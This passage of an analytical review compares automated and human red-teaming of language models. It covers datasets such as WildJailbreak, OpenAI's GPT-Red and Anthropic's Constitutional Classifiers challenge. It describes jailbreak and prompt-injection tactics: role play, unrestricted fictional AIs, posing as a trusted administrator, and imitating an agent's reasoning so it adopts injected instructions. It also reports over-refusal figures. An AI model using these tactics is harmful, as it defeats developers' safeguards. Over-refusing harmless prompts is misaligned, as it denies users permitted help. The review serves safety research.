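Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, found a flaw in the curiosity reward that may explain some of this. The reward depends on a new attack's average similarity to all earlier ones, and when the history is long, each added attack barely changes that average. Suppose an attacker has written 10,000 attacks and then finds an odd one whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. After 100 copies of the odd attack, its average similarity is only about 0.11, so the next copy gets almost the same novelty reward as the first.

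DiveR-CT instead compares each attack with its nearest neighbours in the history. If it uses ten neighbours, the odd attack's average similarity to them reaches 1 after ten copies, and the attacker has to try something different. Zhao and colleagues also stopped rewarding more harmful replies once the attacks reached a set average level of harm, so the attacker could concentrate on variety. At matched success rates, DiveR-CT's attacks were more varied than those of the curiosity method. It was again compared only with other generators.

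Zhao and colleagues want the attacker to cover the encoder's map of possible texts uniformly, but real attacks are not spread evenly over it. Such an attacker would write many prompts that nobody would send and relatively few of the requests for scam emails and racist jokes that make up most real attacks. This would be a serious fault in a dataset meant to estimate how often a safeguard fails in use. It matters less in a search for rare attacks, where a few useful finds can justify many useless prompts, provided that the encoder places rare attacks away from common ones.

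### Attacks written in character

All these methods start from a list of harms, goals or example prompts. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that such starting points limit the results, so they use descriptions of people instead. The descriptions come from a public collection that language models wrote from web text. A model with weak safety training reads a description of, for example, a pharmacist or an engineer, and writes a harmful request from that person's point of view.

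Six small models then answer a first batch of requests, and each request gets a point for every model that gives a harmful reply. Diao and colleagues trained another model, the verifier, to predict this score from the request alone, so they could screen a much larger batch without collecting replies. The attacker then rewrites low-scoring requests. The 820 requests with a predicted score of 6 became a dataset called AutoRed-Hard, and the 6,342 with a score of 5 became AutoRed-Medium.

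Diao and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of prompts. The Hard set scored 0.83 and the Medium set 0.80, while the five other generators they tested scored between 0.29 and 0.67. By this measure, the personas produced more variety than templates and rewritten seeds. But as with the simulated users described earlier, different personas can spread prompts out without bringing them closer to what real people write.

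The study includes human-written prompts only in its tests of attack success and of how easily models recognise harm. On GPT-4o, 82% of AutoRed's Hard prompts succeeded, compared with at most 3.1% of the prompts in four datasets that Diao and colleagues class as human red-teaming. The comparison is uneven because AutoRed's prompts had been filtered for success and disguise their purpose. The other four sets apparently ask for harmful things openly, and GPT-4o recognised at least 99% of their prompts as harmful. A fairer comparison would use human jailbreaks that had passed the same kind of filter.

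Disguise also makes it harder to tell whether the AutoRed prompts are really attacks. DeepSeek's model identified only 7.8% of the Hard prompts as potentially harmful, but the judge rated the model's replies to 84% of them unsafe. Diao and colleagues conclude that the prompts hide harmful intent well. Some could also be fairly ordinary technical questions whose answers the judge rated too harshly.

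Filtering for success also narrowed the range of personas. Of the personas behind the Hard prompts, 55% came from healthcare, construction and manufacturing. Half were advanced practitioners, only 57 of the 820 were beginners, and about 2% had a negative attitude. If real attacks are often simple, as they appear to be in the chat logs, a set dominated by calm experts will miss many ordinary attacks, even if its embeddings are far apart.

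### Coverage, diversity and fidelity together

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta, January 2026) scores a generator on three measures in addition to its success rate. It starts from 14 safety policies, each of which describes a category of harm, such as privacy violations or election misinformation.

Their "coverage" is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the generated prompts work, after the removal of near-duplicates. Diversity is the number of distinct topics in a sample of 1,000 successful prompts for a policy. Fidelity compares generated prompts with real ones from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model on the real prompts and used it to compute perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. If PPL_D is the perplexity of the real prompts and PPL_p that of the generated prompts for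 policy p, then

Fidelity = (1/P) Σ PPL_D / PPL_p,

where P is the number of policies. A fidelity of 0.5 means roughly that the generated prompts are twice as perplexing as the real ones.

Hu and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 to generate attacks on Llama 3.1. They first used Gemma without further training, then trained it to be more likely to generate prompts like those that had succeeded.

| Version of the generator | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success rate | Topics per policy | Fidelity |
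|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, told to avoid a topic already used | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Untrained, steered towards users' wording | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Trained on successes | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on successes, similar ones removed | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained on successes and users' wording | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
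| Trained with both changes | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Pushing the untrained model towards more topics or more natural wording made it succeed less often. Training on successes alone improved coverage but reduced the number of topics and the fidelity, much as reward narrowed the attackers in the previous experiments. Removing similar examples from the training data almost doubled the number of topics but slightly reduced success. The version with both changes beat the untrained model on all four measures. It still had fewer topics than the most diverse trained version and lower fidelity than the most natural one, so the trade-off remained among the trained versions.

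Training also helped the generator with harms it was not trained on. When Hu and colleagues trained it on nine policies, its success rate on the other five rose by a factor of two to four. This generalisation began to weaken with more than 3,000 training examples per policy, which they attribute to overfitting on tactics that worked for the nine training policies.

None of the three measures captures coverage of real attacks. A generator can "cover" the privacy policy with a thousand prompts that resemble nothing a real attacker has sent. Fidelity does use real user prompts, from ShareGPT, but most of them are presumably harmless, so an attack scores well if it sounds like an ordinary request. The fidelity score also rises with predictability and has no upper limit, so one very predictable request, repeated, would score above 1, higher than the real prompts themselves.

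This is the wrong incentive for covering rare attacks. To raise fidelity, Hu and colleagues trained the generator to prefer its most predictable successful prompts to its least predictable ones. Some of the unpredictable prompts were probably clumsy, but unusual attacks would tend to be among them. In the table, adding the preference for users' wording to training lowered the number of topics both times. A better test of realism would compare the whole range of generated attacks with that of real ones, including how many of each are unpredictable.

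### GPT-Red and human red-teamers

OpenAI's work on GPT-Red includes the most direct comparison with people. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker settle on a narrow class of strategies. They got more variety by training it against many defenders with different weaknesses, and by letting it test attacks on a defender and read the results before submitting its final one.

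A simple example shows why the two changes work together. Suppose there are three defenders, each vulnerable to a different specialised tactic that works on it 90% of the time and never works on the other two. A general tactic works 60% of the time on each. An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart does best with the general tactic, because each specialised one works only 30% of the time on average. If the attacker can test a defender first, it can reach 90%, but only by learning all three specialised tactics.

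The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are varied is weaker than the evidence that they work. Wallace and colleagues read samples and judged them diverse. They also took attacks that an early version had developed against one of nine defenders and replayed them on the other eight, and the attacks often failed. That suggests the attacker had adapted to each defender, but an attack can fail on a new model because of a detail of wording, so the tactics may have differed less than the failures imply.

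The human attacks came from a public prompt-injection competition in late 2025. Its benchmark, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), contains 2,679 successful attacks on 41 kinds of behaviour. The organisers included at most nine attacks for each pairing of model and behaviour, so the benchmark shows what kinds of attack people found better than it shows how often they used them.

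OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios without the human attacks and had GPT-Red write new attacks against the same target, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. Some of that advantage comes from testing attacks beforehand. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model told to attack, did about as well as the humans with one attempt and much better when it could test its attacks first.

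The 13% may also understate what the humans achieved as a group, which matters more for breadth than the average competitor's result. Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate, which could mean the share of human attempts that worked. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance, 20 people making one attempt each on the same scenario would have a 94% chance of at least one success.

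The strongest evidence for generated attacks comes from a model trained to resist them. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then replayed human attacks from the competition against it. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one apparent success was a grading error. In the hardest groups of GPT-Red attacks that it had not trained on, it resisted between just over half and 89%. So any tactics found only in the human attacks did no visible harm in this test. However, people had written those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

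These results cover prompt injection much better than jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on requests for forbidden content and on multi-turn attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a jailbreak test built from difficult multi-turn attacks from internal red-teaming. On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats the scores as a rough guide, but they provide no evidence that the progress against prompt injection carried over to jailbreaks.

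### Attacks that no log contains

During training, GPT-Red learned to write text imitating the defending agent's reasoning, which led the agent to treat the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. The tactic succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. It was new to Wallace and colleagues, although other researchers found it independently at about the same time.

GPT-Red would get no credit for this new tactic under a measure of coverage based on past attacks. The tactic would score the same as a page of nonsense, because neither matches anything in a log from the month before. A developer could partly correct for this by dating both generated and real attacks, then checking whether kinds of attack that the generator wrote in January first appear in real traffic later in the year. This would still undercount useful discoveries, because if the developer fixes the weakness in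 February, attackers may never use the tactic.

Human red-teamers can look ahead in the same way, but they often don't. The Anthropic collection, for example, lacks attacks involving malicious code and malevolent characters. A grid with a row for cybercrime and a column for role play would have filled both gaps quickly. Generators are most useful for attacks like these, which someone already knows about but a crowd of red-teamers neglects.

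The evidence is thinner for attacks that nobody has listed. GPT-Red's discovery shows that a trained attacker can go beyond its instructions, and one such case is stronger evidence here than any diversity score. But the system card describes GPT-Red as strongest at injections that use "human-like strategies", and its successful attack on a vending-machine business run by an AI agent used a very old one, pretending to be a trusted administrator. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. Counting those would require sorting both sets of attacks by tactic, not just comparing success rates of 84% and 13%.

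## Counting the tactics in real users' jailbreaks

In *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities sorted real and generated attacks by tactic. They extracted tactics from public chat logs and, in the same way, from attacks written by machines and paid workers. They then had language models combine the real tactics into new attacks. They call the method WildTeaming and the resulting dataset WildJailbreak.

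### From chat logs to a list of tactics

The logs were LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with a range of chatbots, and WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers worked in four steps:

1. They took single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt or the reply.
2. They sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small open model with light safety training, and kept it if a classifier called Llama Guard judged the new reply harmful. Such a model refuses many plain harmful requests, so a prompt that gets past it probably contains some kind of trick. About 16,850 prompts remained.
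3. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics, such as role play, coded language and claims of a good cause. GPT-4 then reduced every prompt to its plain request and listed all the tactics in it, defining new ones where nothing on the list fitted.
4. A program compared the embeddings of the definitions and grouped similar ones into clusters. Each cluster counts as one tactic.

GPT-4 found 105,438 instances of tactics, about six per prompt, and the clustering reduced them to 5,688 different tactics.

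### Comparing samples of different sizes

The researchers also counted tactics in other collections. The DAN templates come from the collection described in *Do Anything Now* (2023) and are jailbreaks that people shared on Reddit, Discord and various websites. PAIR, TAP and PAP are automated methods from 2023 and early 2024. TAP extends PAIR, and PAP uses persuasion techniques. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset, which includes the crowdworkers' attacks.

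| Source | Prompts | Instances of tactics | Different tactics | Fewest to expect in 398 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 43,220 | 2,526 | 128 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 62,218 | 3,903 | 173 |
| Both logs | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 134 |
| DAN templates | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 305 |
| PAIR | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 161 |
| TAP | 398 | 1,861 | 149 | 149 |
| PAP | 398 | 1,564 | 118 | 118 |
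| HH-RLHF | 500 | 884 | 66 | 53 |

The logs contain 35 times as many tactics as PAIR's attacks, but they also contain 42 times as many prompts. A larger sample contains more kinds because it has more chances to include rare ones. Biologists have the same problem when they count species. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) explain in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* that the count approaches the true total slowly when many species are rare.

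Suppose a source has 1,000 prompts, in which ten common tactics occur 100 times each and 100 rare tactics occur once each. The full set contains 110 tactics. A random sample of 100 prompts would almost certainly include all ten common tactics but only about ten rare ones, or about 20 in total. Someone comparing these counts would conclude that the full set came from far more inventive attackers, even though both sets come from the same source.

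Rarefaction removes this effect by calculating how many kinds each source would show at the same sample size. If a source has N prompts and S tactics, and tactic i occurs in Nᵢ of the prompts, the expected number of tactics in k randomly chosen prompts is

E(k) = S − Σ C(N − Nᵢ, k) / C(N, k),

where the sum runs over the tactics and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each fraction is the chance that none of the k prompts contains tactic i, so the sum is the number of tactics that the smaller sample should miss. *A majority of HIV persistence during antiretroviral therapy* applies the same formula to distinct virus sequences.

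The WildTeaming table does not give the Nᵢ needed to calculate E(k) exactly, but it gives enough to calculate a minimum. A tactic that occurs at least once in N prompts has at least a k/N chance of appearing in a random k of them, so E(k) is at least S × k/N. The last column of the table gives this minimum for 398 prompts, the size of the two smallest samples.

At that size, the DAN templates should contain at least 305 tactics, almost twice as many as any of the automated methods. HH-RLHF can't contain more than the 66 found in its 500 prompts, fewer than any automated method. WildChat should contain at least 173, slightly more than PAIR. The minimum for LMSYS is below the figures for PAIR and TAP, so these totals alone don't prove that LMSYS is more varied than they are. LMSYS probably is more varied, because the minimum assumes that every tactic occurs in only one prompt, and tactics in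 LMSYS occur 17 times on average.

These automated attacks therefore used a narrower range of tactics than the jailbreaks people shared online, but a wider range than the attacks by paid workers. The order stays the same if the samples have equal numbers of tactic instances instead of prompts. HH-RLHF has 884 instances in total, and in samples of that size PAIR should have at least 77 different tactics, TAP 71 and PAP 67.

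Neither human collection is a neutral standard. The DAN collection contains templates that somebody thought were worth sharing, so it presumably leaves out many dull or failed attempts. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers attacked early assistants over several messages, so they may have had less need to combine tactics in any one prompt. Their prompts contain 1.8 tactics on average, while those from PAIR contain 4.6.

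The automated methods also reflect their instructions. PAIR's instructions mention the tactic of supplying the opening words of the reply, and PAIR uses it repeatedly. A generator with better instructions, or one of the later systems that reward variety, might do better than these three.

### How much one real log misses

One sample of real jailbreaks can miss most of the tactics in another. The totals for the two logs add up to 6,429 tactics, but together the logs contain only 5,688 distinct ones, so 741 occur in both. WildChat therefore lacks 71% of the tactics in LMSYS, and LMSYS lacks 81% of those in WildChat. Even a generated dataset that lacked three quarters of WildChat's tactics would cover WildChat better than the nearly 8,000 real jailbreaks in LMSYS do.

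Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have never caught, a method called capture-recapture. They tag n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂ animals, of which m have tags. If all the animals are equally easy to catch, the tagged share of the later catch should match the tagged share of the whole population, N. So m/n₂ = n₁/N, and

N = n₁n₂/m.

If we treat the two logs as the two catches, N is 2,526 × 3,903 / 741, or about 13,300 tactics. Together, the logs would then contain about 43% of the tactics in use.

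Jailbreak tactics probably violate all four assumptions that *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists for capture-recapture: the population does not change, no tag is lost or misidentified, the catches are independent, and every member is equally likely to be caught.

The clearest violation is that some tactics are much easier to catch than others. Almost any large log will include role play, but both logs may miss a trick known to a few people. As *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* explains, such differences make the lists overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimate comes out too low. Suppose 500 of the 741 shared tactics are so common that both logs were certain to include them. Without those 500, the estimate would be 2,026 × 3,403 / 241, or about 28,600 tactics, and adding them back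 gives a total of about 29,100.

The estimate could also be too high. The logs come from different services, and users of one may prefer tactics that don't suit the other's models. This would reduce the overlap, and *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that negative dependence between sources inflates the estimated total. New tactics also appear over time, so a log that runs later than the other will contain some that didn't exist when the other ended.

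Clustering can cause errors like those from misread tags. The figure of 741 depends on each tactic falling into the same cluster whether the researchers processed the logs separately or together. If they clustered the combined data afresh, some clusters may have merged or split. With 200 fewer tactics in the combined total, the estimate would be about 10,500, and with 200 more it would be about 18,200. It is safer to conclude that many tactics, as WildTeaming defines them, are missing from both logs than to rely on any one estimate.

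These missing tactics probably make up little of the traffic. Schmitz and Rahmann describe the Good–Turing estimate, which puts the chance that the next observation is of a new kind at f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. The WildTeaming table doesn't give f₁, but it can't exceed the 5,688 tactics found. In similar traffic, the estimated chance that the next tactic instance is new is therefore at most 5,688/105,438, or 5.4%.

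So the combined list may include fewer than half of all distinct tactics but cover about 95% or more of the uses of tactics in prompts. Even with that coverage, up to 34 new tactics could appear in the next 100 prompts, because each prompt contains about six tactics. These figures treat the prompts as independent, although many users paste the same templates.

### What the count can't see

The researchers looked only at single-turn conversations, so their list could not include tactics that need several messages. They would have excluded the pathogen conversation in the earlier example.

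The moderation tool excluded further attacks. The researchers kept an attack if the tool flagged either the prompt or the reply, because it sometimes misses subtle prompts. An attack still drops out if the tool misses the reply too, as it might with calm technical instructions. The tool is better at recognising sexual and abusive content, and this shows in the results, where assigning the model a sexual character is among the dominant tactics. How people get sexual stories out of a chatbot may be a poor guide to how they would seek help with a weapon.

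Filtering with Tulu2-7B also excludes any tactic that fails against it, including tactics such as elaborate codes that work only on models capable enough to follow them. The filter lets in prompts that Tulu2 simply failed to refuse. The 35 starting tactics include asking politely and making an unusual request, which are hardly tricks.

The instruction to name every strategy in a prompt encouraged GPT-4 to write long lists, although it was also instructed not to invent irrelevant strategies. Longer prompts have more features to name, so the count probably reflects a prompt's length as well as its ingenuity. The starting list of tactics came from the logs, which may have made GPT-4 better at recognising the tactics of chatbot users than those of other attackers. And because GPT-4 had to identify the harmful request before listing the tactics, it was likely to miss disguises that hid the request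 from it.

Two of the clusters overlap, and one of them groups unrelated tactics. The first covers creating an imaginary entity to carry out the harmful request. The second, about rule-breaking characters, includes creating an imaginary AI with no ethical guidelines, but it also includes threats to the model's existence.

How finely someone sorts the attacks can completely change whether a dataset seems to miss any tactics. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) sorts jailbreaks into ten patterns, and those based on pretending are the most common. LMSYS and WildChat would probably each contain all ten. When the attacks are sorted into 5,688 clusters, each dataset misses most of what the other contains, but some of the missing tactics are small variations on ones it has.

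### Composing new attacks from real tactics

WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 prompts, each with a suitable reply. About 50,000 are plain harmful requests that GPT-4 wrote for 13 categories of risk. GPT-4 and an open model, Mixtral, rewrote these requests using randomly chosen tactics, which produced 82,728 harmful jailbreaks after filtering. The rest are harmless prompts, included so that a model trained on them learns not to refuse everything that sounds suspicious. About 50,000 of these are ordinary questions that resemble harmful ones, and 78,706 look like jailbreaks.

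Each rewritten prompt started from two to seven tactics. With 500 tactics, there are 20.7 million possible sets of three, so the generator can produce combinations that appear in no log. A real attacker might use some of these later. The generator can also apply a tactic that users tried on sexual stories to fraud or cybercrime, which would help with subjects that are scarce in the logs.

To test this as a way of finding attacks, the researchers gave WildTeaming and PAIR 30 attempts at each harmful goal and measured how often each method found one, two and up to five sufficiently different attacks that worked. Averaged over those five counts, WildTeaming succeeded 88% of the time against the open model Vicuna, and PAIR 60%. Against GPT-4, the figures were 60% and 45%. WildTeaming's successful attacks also contained 1.3 to 2.1 times as many different tactics as PAIR's, depending on the target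 model.

However, the average similarity of all the successful attacks was almost the same for the two methods, at about 0.53, probably because differences between the goals hid the difference in tactics.

Recombining tactics can't supply one that isn't on the list, and WildJailbreak uses only a small part of the list. Its harmful jailbreaks come from the 500 most frequent clusters, which leaves out 5,188, or 91% of the tactics found. Each omitted tactic occurs at least once, so together they account for at least 5% of all instances. Leaving them out avoids some badly labelled clusters, but it also removes the rare tactics that make real logs useful for studying the tail.

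The researchers also note that the generator sometimes left out tactics it was given, depending on how relevant they were, so choosing a tactic doesn't guarantee that it appears in the attack. They removed some prompts with common openings, but "you are a" still occurs 15,371 times in the harmful jailbreaks. Selecting tactics at random also breaks up the combinations in which people use them. The researchers acknowledge that their generated prompts "do not fully resemble in-the-wild user queries" and may carry over the styles of the models that wrote them.

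### Training on the new attacks

To test the data, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 300,000 general examples, with different safety data added. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded after training.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests (HarmBench) | DAN jailbreaks | WildJailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 45.3 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
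| DAN prompts | 53.5 | 27.3 | 68.3 |
| WildJailbreak, plain prompts only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 |
| WildJailbreak, jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 |
| WildJailbreak, 200,000 prompts of all kinds | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 |

Training on the generated data protected better against DAN jailbreaks than training on DAN prompts did. This is good evidence that generated attacks can be useful even when they don't closely resemble what people write. But the prompts themselves may not explain the difference, because WildJailbreak is probably much larger than the DAN data and its replies also differ. The researchers suspect that HH-RLHF did poorly because its preferred replies only had to be better than an alternative, not good enough to imitate.

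DAN is also not a clean test of attacks the model has never seen, because some chatbot users had pasted DAN prompts into the logs. An excerpt from one of these prompts illustrates a tactic on the starting list. Training on WildJailbreak therefore probably taught the model something about DAN's methods, but 14% of the DAN attacks still succeeded.

The much lower 1.7% comes from new prompts that use the same 500 tactics as the training data. It shows that the model learned to recognise those tactics in new combinations, but it doesn't measure how the model handles the 5,188 tactics that were left out. Training on 400 of the tactics and testing on the other 100 would have been a simple way to measure how far the protection extends to unseen tactics.

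In smaller experiments, the researchers varied the amount of WildJailbreak data. With 2,000 examples, the success rate of DAN attacks fell from 74.7% to 33.7%, and with 40,000 it fell to 12.3%. With 60,000 it was 14.3%, although success on WildJailbreak's own test fell from 4.5% to 2.3% over the same range. The DAN test has only 300 prompts, so the small rise could easily be chance, but it is also what one would expect if more examples of the same tactics eventually stop helping against other people's attacks.

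The harmless examples in WildJailbreak also reduced unnecessary refusals. A model trained only on the harmful half refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, while the model trained on both halves refused 1.6%.

### Later collections of real jailbreaks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 partly agree with WildTeaming, but they measure different things and don't repeat its comparison of tactics by source. Creo and colleagues use the most similar data, with about 90% of their 2.2 million conversations coming from LMSYS and WildChat. They found that jailbreak attempts are barely more complex than ordinary chat, which is hard to reconcile with WildTeaming's average of six tactics per prompt. The results differ partly because WildTeaming kept far fewer prompts, and only those that worked on Tulu2, and partly because many of its "tactics" are ordinary features of a request, such as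 politeness or a demand for a particular style.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts attacks that people made in a red-teaming challenge into seven families. Impersonation and fiction appear in 51% of the dialogues. This is consistent with a few tactics being very common, but the seven families are too broad to show how many rare tactics there are.

Human attacks also cluster because people copy each other. In the user study behind *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 41 of the 43 participants in the expert groups imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, and novices arrived at similar strategies by themselves. Some participants asked ChatGPT to write prompts for them, and those prompts worked about as well as others of the same type. Some attacks in real logs may therefore be model-written, which would make the logs resemble generated data more than human-written attacks do.

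*SoK* (2026) surveys published automated attack methods and concludes that most still depend on human-designed strategies, which often produce repetitive prompts. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (2026) says that automation often concentrates on a few tactics and can underrepresent realistic attackers. These descriptions of the literature are consistent with the low counts for PAIR, TAP and PAP, but neither paper adds a new count.

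Which jailbreaks are popular also changes over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses votes on a prompt-sharing site to model which jailbreaks people would have chosen during 2023, and different prompts peaked on different days. In the model, novices favour popular jailbreaks and experienced users follow the latest ones.

*PrompTrend* (2025) monitored online communities and found that 42.9% of jailbreaks appeared first on the chat platform Discord. Those attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time against the models tested, compared with 1.3% for attacks from the code-sharing site GitHub. Researchers who collected jailbreaks only from GitHub would get many of them late and might underestimate how well real attacks work.

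Some attackers try to stay out of such collections. *Do Anything Now* found that jailbreaks usually reached websites about 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. One group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, perhaps because users on Discord had asked each other not to post them on public platforms, to avoid detection.

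## A safeguard trained on generated data and tested by human attackers

Attackers who keep their methods out of public collections may still reveal them for money. Anthropic has repeatedly paid people to break a safeguard it trained on generated data, and the results show how well such data can prepare a safeguard for human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original safeguard, a pair of guard models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

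The safeguard mainly targets the universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous subject. Using those answers to make a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur usually can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice would be much less useful.

### From a written list to training data

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. In the chemical weapons version, the blocked categories cover obtaining, producing and delivering the most dangerous chemicals. The allowed list is much longer and includes school chemistry, household products, and even crimes outside this safeguard's scope, such as running a Ponzi scheme.

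A version of Claude without safety training writes questions for every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filters out refusals. A program then translates the texts, rewords them, changes the standing instructions that accompany them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. The classifiers generally caught more attacks when Sharma and colleagues trained them on more data or more kinds of change.

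Automated red-teaming can supply further examples. A model receives descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and writes new attacks, including long conversations that it outlines first and then fills in. Many of these attacks got past the target's defences but didn't get an answer to the question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers therefore kept only attacks whose answers resembled an unguarded model's. These attacks and the harmless questions added for balance generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. Although a language model wrote the data, many of the techniques in it came from people.

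Including the harmless half of the list also helped the classifiers catch attacks, improving their robustness by over 40%. Developers set a classifier's threshold so that it rarely blocks innocent users. If the classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons work, they have to set the threshold so leniently that more attacks get through.

### Checking the prompt and the reply

The input classifier scores the user's prompt. The output classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it as soon as the score passes a threshold. Both are language models that Anthropic trained further for this one task.

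The output classifier helps explain how generated data could work against attacks it doesn't resemble. Useful answers to a request for a dangerous procedure all have to contain much the same information, however the request is worded. A classifier that recognises this information can block it even if the training data lacked the tactic used to get it. The developer then depends less on anticipating attackers' tactics and more on covering dangerous answers, which experts can list fairly systematically. Sharma and colleagues had also tried training a model to resist attacks that had already succeeded, but the protection didn't reliably carry over between settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code.

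### A bounty on the prototype

The first large test used a prototype and a bounty programme run with HackerOne, which pays people to report security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, 183 were active over two months. They all received the same ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points for relevant details as an unguarded model's answers did on average. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and a survey that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task (90% interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400).

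Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, and nine of them contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no participant answered more than six questions, even when all their reports were combined.

The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A safeguard that refuses this much will stop many attacks even if it has learned little about them, so the bounty result alone is weak evidence of the training data's quality.

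Replaying the participants' prompts gives better evidence. In a random tenth of them, 14% worked against a model with only ordinary safety training, and 0.5% worked once both classifiers were added. Even fewer worked against an improved version, which refused only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. The prompts weren't written to attack the improved version, but the result shows that the protection didn't depend on blocking nearly half of all conversations.

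### A test on generated attacks

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers on the chemical weapons constitution, this time without data from automated red-teaming. The harmless examples from red-teaming had been too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier.

The test attacks combined known jailbreaks, text transformations and ideas from Anthropic's red-teamers, and all of them had worked against an unguarded model. A held-out set of 5,681 attacks used only components missing from the training data. An attack succeeded if the answer covered at least about a quarter of the topics that an unguarded model typically covered, which was a less strict standard than the bounty's.

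Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post published with the paper, reports that classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions, which suggested the system would also resist universal jailbreaks.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The effect was larger for chemistry. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry-related conversations from WildChat and wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions. Harmless requests, like attacks, include rare kinds on which a safeguard can fail without much effect on its overall score.

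The held-out attacks were also a weaker test than they appear. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier did better on them than on attacks built from familiar components. They suggest that the unfamiliar attacks made the model's answers worse, which made those answers look more suspicious. A human attacker would probably keep adjusting the attack until the answers improved. The researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of their test jailbreaks as possible within limits on false alarms. If those jailbreaks included the held-out ones, the 4.4% figure makes the safeguard look somewhat better than it is.

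### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of the system online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

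Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 as people who had already got past the classifiers on the first question. So 4 in 339 is the share of that group who finished, not the share of all attackers who succeeded. The four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The whole group averaged only about 11 hours each, so many of the others may have stopped too early.

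Passing answers usually contained less than an unguarded model would have given. On seven of the eight questions, they averaged between 59% and 75% of the unguarded model's points, and on the other they scored slightly higher than it did. Anthropic notes that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so these scores don't show how much detail the jailbreaks could have produced.

The rules helped attackers in other ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the procedure to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the defence.

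### Generated and human attacks side by side

Classifiers trained on generated data cut the success rate by 95% on generated attacks and by 96% on replayed prompts from the bounty. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different classifiers and different standards of success. The human prompts were also much weaker to begin with. Only about 16% worked even against an unguarded model, and the rest often failed because participants had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the guard.

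Measuring the best attack instead of the average one leads to a different conclusion. No transformation among the generated attacks got the system to answer every question, but people found a universal jailbreak for a similar system within a week. They could see what failed and adjust, while the generated prompts were fixed in advance. A 4.4% success rate on fixed prompts therefore gives little idea of how long the system would resist someone who keeps trying.

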